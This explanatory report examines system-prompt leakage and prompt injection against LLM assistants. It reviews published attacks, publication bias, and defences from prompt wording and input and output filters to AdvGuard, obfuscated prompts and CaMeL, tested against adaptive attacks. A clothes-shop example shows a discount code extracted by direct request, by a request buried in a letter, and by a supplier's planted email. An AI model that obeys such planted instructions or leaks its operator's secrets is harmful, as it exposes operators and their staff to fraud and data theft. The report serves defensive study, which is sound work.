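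Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders check what a company has told its model to do. This was a good reason to let people read Grok's prompt after the second of xAI's incidents, in May 2025, when Grok had made racially charged statements. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI models also asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but that report goes to regulators and need not be public.

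Anthropic and xAI evidently think that the benefits of publishing these prompts outweigh any help to attackers. But they know the text will be public, so they can leave out anything sensitive. The institute cites Willison's observation that Anthropic's published prompts omitted the descriptions of the model's tools. An attacker who wants an assistant to send data out would probably find those descriptions more useful than rules about tone. Voluntary publication therefore shows that a company can write a prompt that is safe to disclose, but it is weak evidence that disclosure is safe for prompts a company expected to keep private.

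The case for secrecy is that leaked rules help with later attacks. According to Invicti, OWASP treats hidden context exposure mainly as a problem that makes other risks worse. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a support chatbot whose prompt includes the name of the customer tier that receives premium service. An attacker who learns the name can pose as a premium customer. The clothes shop could have the same problem even if its prompt contained no secret code. If its prompt included a rule to approve refunds below $50 without asking a manager, a dishonest customer who had read the rule would claim $49 to avoid the manager's review.

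Two cases from 2026 give this argument some support. Researchers at the security company Varonis found a chain of flaws, named CoSnitch, that made Copilot leak sensitive data. The headline of TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* attributes their success to continually asking Copilot about itself. Microsoft has since patched the flaws. The attack in the Quarkslab account begins with the names of the assistant's components and ends with a search of its internal documents.

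Neither case shows how much the leaked details contributed. Quarkslab used the same kind of request throughout, so the team might have obtained the documents even without knowing anything about the components. The Grok attack, as SC Media describes it, did not depend on knowing any private rules. To measure how much a leaked system prompt helps, researchers could give two groups of attackers the same product and amount of time, but show the prompt to only one group.

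The harm therefore depends mostly on what the hidden text contains and what the product relies on it to do. SecureFlag rates exposure as informational when the text has no secrets or security rules, so the leak of Sydney's name was minor by that standard. It rates exposure as critical when the text contains passwords or when access control depends on keeping the text secret.

### Which cases become public

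Published cases say very little about how often attacks succeed, because a leak makes a story and a refusal usually does not. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of attempts to break a product succeed, and that people publish a success with probability $s$ and a failure with probability $f$. The share of published accounts that describe a success is then

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

If 1 per cent of extraction attempts succeed, and people publish half of the successes but only one in a thousand failures, about 83 per cent of published accounts will describe a success. A reader could easily conclude that most products leak, even though 99 per cent of attempts failed.

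Reports of failed attacks are rarely widely read, but Irarrázaval's email challenge was, partly because thousands of attempts had produced nothing. El Yadini's account is unusual too, because it includes the refusals that came before the first leak. If he had published only the successful request, the assistant would have looked much easier to break.

Commercial interests add to the bias. Several of these reports come from companies that sell security products or testing, and a striking attack is good publicity for them. This affects which findings they publish and how alarming the headlines are, but it does not make the findings false. Microsoft, for example, confirmed the EchoLeak flaw by fixing it.

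Real thefts tend to be underreported. A criminal who steals data through a planted instruction has good reason to keep the method quiet, and the victim may never find out, especially if the assistant's answer gives no sign of the attack. An operator that discovers a leak may also choose not to announce it. But a student who extracts a system prompt can post a screenshot within minutes. Public cases therefore probably exaggerate how easily products fail and miss some of the most harmful indirect attacks.

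## Which defences help against which route

Operators can rarely retrain the model they use, but they can change its prompt, filter its inputs and outputs, and limit what its tools can do. These measures act at different points, so one that blocks a customer's direct request for a secret may not stop instructions hidden in a supplier's email.

### Changes to the prompt

The easiest measure is to reword the confidentiality instruction. Sahu and colleagues tried firmer wording, which reduced leaks on all seven models they tested. *PSM* (2025) treats the wording as an optimisation problem and uses a language model to guide the search for a prompt that leaks less but stays useful.

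An instruction can forbid the assistant to reveal the discount code, whether the request comes from the customer, her letter or the supplier's email. The assistant can't apply the same ban to an employee's mail, because it has to show the employee that mail.

Marking untrusted text mainly defends against planted instructions. Before the assistant reads an email, software encloses it in tags or random characters, and the prompt tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. This does little against a direct attack, because the customer's message is the request the assistant is supposed to answer. It can help against a request buried in a letter of complaint if the letter arrives as an attachment. If the customer pastes the letter into the chat window, the software can't easily separate it from her own words.

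*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two prompt defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while doing simulated tasks. One defence used markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. The researchers then had a language model write variations, tested them on the defended agent, and kept developing the best ones. The resulting attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. One attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, so reminding the model of that task didn't help.

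### Filters in front of the model

An input filter checks text before it reaches the model and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Most are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. The operator can filter chat messages, incoming emails or both.

A simpler filter uses perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens,

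$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here, $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Encoded or scrambled text has a much higher perplexity, so the filter can catch some disguised requests, but a request in plain English will pass.

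Averaging over the whole text also weakens this filter against buried requests. Suppose a letter contains 400 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and 20 scrambled tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The whole letter then has a perplexity of only 26. To catch the scrambled passage, the filter would have to score short stretches of text separately.

Evertz and colleagues tested three input filters and two ways of marking untrusted text by attacking four agents through their tools. The filters were a perplexity filter, a check that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether the input was malicious, and PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta. The defences reduced the attacks' success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, depending on the model, but every agent still leaked the secret. Llama 3.1 70B leaked it most often, in 24.35 per cent of attempts.

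These results are averages over all five defences, with only 20 attempts per defence, so they can't show which defence worked best. A reduction by a factor of 2.5 could mean that each defence blocked 60 per cent of the attacks that would have succeeded, or that three defences blocked all of them and two blocked none. The results also don't measure how well the defences handle a customer's request in the chat window, because every attack arrived through a tool.

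Attackers who adapt to a filter do much better. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of the four filters they tested, and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth. The search used each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker would seldom see, but participants in an online contest also found hundreds of attacks that got past the filters. Many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful, and one resembled an office note about a new company policy. A filter strict enough to block such texts would also block many real office notes.

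Filters already reject many harmless messages; the table gives the rates for five of them. In January 2026, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* reported that defences trained on attack examples tend to learn surface cues, such as words that often appear in attacks.

| Filter | Standard messages | Messages with suspicious words | Same messages without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
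| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper claims that a single suspicious word raises rejections by 40 to 50 percentage points. This claim is based on the first two columns of figures, where it holds for only two of the five filters. Those columns also use different sets of messages, and each message in the second set contains three suspicious words. The last two columns allow a fairer comparison because only the words change. Removing the suspicious words eliminated most of the rejections by ProtectAI and PromptGuard 2, but hardly any of Deepset's. Some filters therefore reject harmless text mainly because of suspicious words, while others do so mainly for different reasons.

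If the clothes shop received 1,000 harmless messages a day, PromptGuard 2 would reject 74 of them, based on its rejection rate for standard messages. If the shop also received ten attacks and the filter caught nine, only about one in nine rejected messages would be an attack.

The same paper reports a different shortcut in models trained to resist injections, which is to reject a request because of its position in the prompt. The researchers gave Llama 3 two harmless general-knowledge questions in one prompt. After training with StruQ, a method that teaches a model to separate instructions from data, it rejected 6 per cent of the first questions and 90 per cent of the second. The original model rejected 4 per cent or fewer in either position. A model that rejects later requests might refuse one hidden at the end of the customer's letter, but it would also refuse an honest customer's second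 question. The training does not stop a determined attacker either, since Nasr and colleagues defeated StruQ in every case they tried.

### Detecting an attack across a conversation

A filter that judges each message separately can miss an attack spread over many messages. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, addressed this with AdvGuard, a filter that keeps track of a whole session:

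1. A classifier scores each incoming message and blocks obvious extraction attempts.
2. The software compares each remaining message with earlier ones and links it to the most similar, provided they are similar enough. Repeated rewordings of one request gradually form a cluster.
3. A statistical test picks out unusually large and closely linked clusters.
4. A second classifier examines the pattern of links to distinguish an extraction attempt from harmless repetition, such as a user revising a text. If it detects an attempt, the software blocks the rest of the session.

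In tests that mixed extraction messages with harmless ones, AdvGuard caught between 91 and 100 per cent of the extraction messages and rejected at most 3.4 per cent of the harmless ones. PromptGuard caught only about 35 per cent of the messages from one automated attacker. Nayan and colleagues also let two attack programs revise their requests after each reply. With AdvGuard in place, at most 9 per cent of prompts leaked in full, compared with 74 to 98 per cent without a defence.

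Cluster analysis starts only when a cluster contains 30 messages, so a customer who needs five tries faces only the first classifier. That classifier caught 69 per cent of attacks in one test and at least 95 per cent in another. Nayan and colleagues also exclude attackers who spread their messages over several accounts.

The AdvGuard evaluation did not test buried requests separately. A customer who kept resending a letter with small changes would probably create a cluster of similar messages, but so might an honest customer correcting a draft. AdvGuard offers no protection against hidden instructions from a supplier, because it monitors only the messages that users type.

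*Proxy Barrier* describes a simpler check, in which a second language model only has to repeat each message. If the second model does anything else, the software blocks the message as an attack. The paper reports up to 98.8 per cent effectiveness. Nasr and colleagues got past a related check, in which a model must repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. Their attacks let the checking model repeat the key correctly but still changed what the main model did.

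### Replacing the prompt with a stand-in

Another approach aims to make the extracted text useless to an attacker. ProxyPrompt, which Zhuang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the operator's prompt with an optimised stand-in. The model can still do its original task, but the text an attacker extracts neither reproduces the task nor reveals the sensitive details. In tests on 264 combinations of model and prompt, ProxyPrompt protected 250 (94.70 per cent), while the next best defence protected 113 (42.80 per cent).

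Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, developed a similar method. For an original prompt $s$, they search for a replacement $s'$ that produces the same replies:

$$\min_{s'} \sum_{u \in U} \ell(s, s', u)$$

$U$ is a set of sample user messages, and $\ell$ measures how much the model's output changes when $s'$ replaces $s$. The search starts from random content, so the replacement need not resemble the original wording.

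The first version used ordinary tokens as the replacement, which still revealed information. The replacement for an instruction to reply in a pirate accent was mostly gibberish but included the words "Speak pirate tone". The second version used vectors, the lists of numbers that a model converts its tokens into. A vector need not correspond to any word, so the model has no original text to copy.

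Pape and colleagues attacked the second version with the 105 extraction requests from Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's early study. About 27 of those requests recovered at least 90 per cent of the ordinary pirate prompt, but none succeeded against the vectors. The researchers recovered fragments such as "pirate accent" only with full access to both the model and the vectors.

ProxyPrompt optimises partly for poor extraction, while Pape and colleagues optimise only for matching replies and rely on the random start to conceal the original wording. Most of Pape and colleagues' test prompts were only about ten tokens long, although their method worked on one longer prompt from a real product. To use the vector version, an operator needs access to the model's internal representation of text, which most commercial APIs don't provide.

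A stand-in that produces the same answers to ordinary questions also reveals the same information through them, so an inverter like the one Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained should recover about as much as before. Pape and colleagues tested requests for the prompt and attempts to decode the vectors, but not this kind of inference.

This is a particular problem for the discount code. If the assistant has to write the code on staff orders, a good stand-in must still allow the model to produce it. A customer might then obtain the code through a direct request or a hidden instruction. Stand-ins are therefore better suited to protecting a prompt whose wording is valuable than one that contains a password.

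Neither method protects a user's email from an indirect injection. Both replace the system prompt $s$ in the earlier notation $\langle s, u, d \rangle$. The emails are in $d$, and the model must be able to read them, so an attacker can still plant an instruction to reveal their contents. A replacement prompt could at most keep the supplier from obtaining the wording of the shop's prompt.

### Filters after the model

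An output filter checks the model's reply before anyone receives it, so it doesn't have to recognise the attack. It can block a reply that contains the exact code, whether the request was made openly, buried in a letter or planted in an email.

However, a search for the code misses altered copies and partial hints, just as the exact-match definition of a leak does. In the early study just mentioned, Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that looked for runs of five words from the prompt, and concluded that such filters are insufficient in general.

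Nayan and colleagues compared several defences against the same automated attacker. The table gives their results for Llama 3.2. The second column shows how closely the extracted text matched the meaning of the real prompt, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Defence | Prompts leaked in full | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0.97 |
| Protective instructions before and after the user's message | 81% | 0.85 |
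| Output filter | 12% | 0.38 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 3% | 0.14 |
| Statistical check and dummy prompt | 2% | 0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 1% | 0.16 |

The output filter did far better than the extra instructions, but it let through more of the prompt's meaning than the last three defences did. On Qwen 2.5, 33 per cent of prompts leaked in full despite the filter, and similarity was 0.63. All four models compared were fairly old and had open weights, so the results may not carry over to current commercial models.

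The statistical check estimates whether a reply reveals the prompt, and replaces a suspicious reply with one generated from a dummy prompt. When an ordinary filter blocks a reply, the attacker learns that she was close, which is how some players in the SaTML contest confirmed their guesses. A normal-looking replacement gives her less information.

A filter on chat replies also misses text that leaves through a tool. The shop's assistant could email the code to the supplier and then give the employee a harmless summary. So the operator also needs to check every tool call, including emails and web requests. Even then, the operator has to specify what the filter should look for. It can search for one discount code, but an employee's inbox contains thousands of details, many of which she sends to other people every day for good reasons.

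### Limits on data and tools

The access control described earlier protects the code most reliably because it keeps the code out of the model's input. The assistant can still handle staff orders by calling a discount tool that checks the employee's login and applies the discount itself. The tool has to check the login because an attacker could get the model to report wrongly that she is an employee.

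Mail is harder to protect because the assistant has to receive messages to summarise them. The operator can, however, restrict how it sends information out. An assistant that reads mail but cannot send anything may follow a planted instruction without giving the supplier any information. If it has to send mail, software can hold each message until the employee approves it, even if the model ignores its instructions. In Irarrázaval's email challenge, by contrast, the rule against sending mail without approval was only an instruction in the prompt.

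A list of approved destinations is not enough to stop data leaks if one of them can pass data on. The EchoLeak attack, for example, sent data out through a trusted Microsoft service.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an assistant keep its tools while limiting what outside text can make it do. It separates the user's trusted instructions, which determine the steps of a task, from the untrusted data that those steps process. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the supplier's latest email and send the summary to her manager:

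1. One model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: fetch the email, summarise it, send the result to the manager.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the operator's rules allow that data to go to that recipient.

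A planted instruction can make the summary false or misleading, but it can't add a step that sends the code to the supplier, because the model that plans the steps never reads the email. The model that does read the email doesn't need the code.

Listing the steps in advance makes the agent less flexible. If the employee says, "Do whatever the supplier asks in his email", the program can't list them because they depend on untrusted text. Evertz and colleagues note that designs of this kind often reduce an agent's autonomy or work poorly in tasks that involve several tools. They also mention a system that isolates tools from one another and asks for the user's consent before passing information between applications, which interrupts the user more often.

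CaMeL does little against a direct attack. The customer is the user, so CaMeL trusts her message, and a model with the code in its prompt could still disclose it in the chat. The same is true if she hides the request within her own message. If the letter arrives as a separate file, CaMeL can treat it as data.

### What adaptive attacks imply for these figures

Many of the attack success rates that developers report for their defences come from attacks that existed before the defence did. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most of the originally reported rates were near zero. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues defeated all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50 per cent.

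These rates describe attackers with plenty of time, computing power and feedback. Nasr and colleagues tested whether someone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. A customer making one attempt would do far worse. The supplier gets no feedback from the shop's assistant, but he could practise on a copy of the same model and filter if both are publicly available.

Keeping a defence secret may not help much. One of the 12 defences runs an agent a second time with a different task and compares the tool calls. Attacks on it succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this check and 95 per cent when the attacker knew the details. In one set of comparisons, automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

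The 12 defences did not include ProxyPrompt, prompt obfuscation, AdvGuard or CaMeL, so these results don't show that any of the four would fail. But the zero leaks from obfuscated prompts came from requests that other researchers had written before the method existed. AdvGuard faced a harder test, since the attack programs could revise their requests after a refusal, but nobody had designed those programs to evade it. The 14 attack types that Evertz and colleagues used also adapted known techniques. The reductions they reported, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, would probably shrink against an attacker who studied each defence.

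A better-worded instruction can fool a filter, but it doesn't give a model in CaMeL a tool it lacks or change a plan CaMeL wrote before reading the email. To get past CaMeL, an attacker would need to find a mistake in the software or a rule that permits too much.

Weaker defences can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues say that filters block some unsophisticated attacks, and most of the planted instructions that Google found on the public web were unsophisticated.

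### Protections for the clothes shop

The shop should first split its assistant in two, because customers have no reason to talk to a system that can read staff mail.

To defend against the direct attack, the shop should move the discount code into the till software and let staff use it by logging in. It can keep a confidentiality instruction for the rest of the prompt, since this takes almost no effort, but the prompt should not contain anything that would do harm if it leaked. If the code has to stay in the prompt for now, the shop can search each reply for it, limit the number of messages a customer can send, and change the code regularly.

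Moving the code also protects it from the request hidden in the complaint letter. An input filter would add little here, and it might reject genuine complaints because of their wording. The shop could instead have the filter flag unusual letters for staff while the assistant still answers them.

To defend against the supplier's email, the shop should let the staff assistant read and summarise mail but not open web addresses. The assistant should send a message only after an employee has seen the full text and the recipient. Marking outside text is easy to add, but the shop shouldn't rely on it. If employees find the approvals too slow, a design like CaMeL could let routine tasks run without them.

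The supplier could still plant text that makes a summary misleading, for example by changing the bank details on an invoice. Neither moving the code nor closing the exit routes would prevent that, so an employee should check payment details against the shop's own records.
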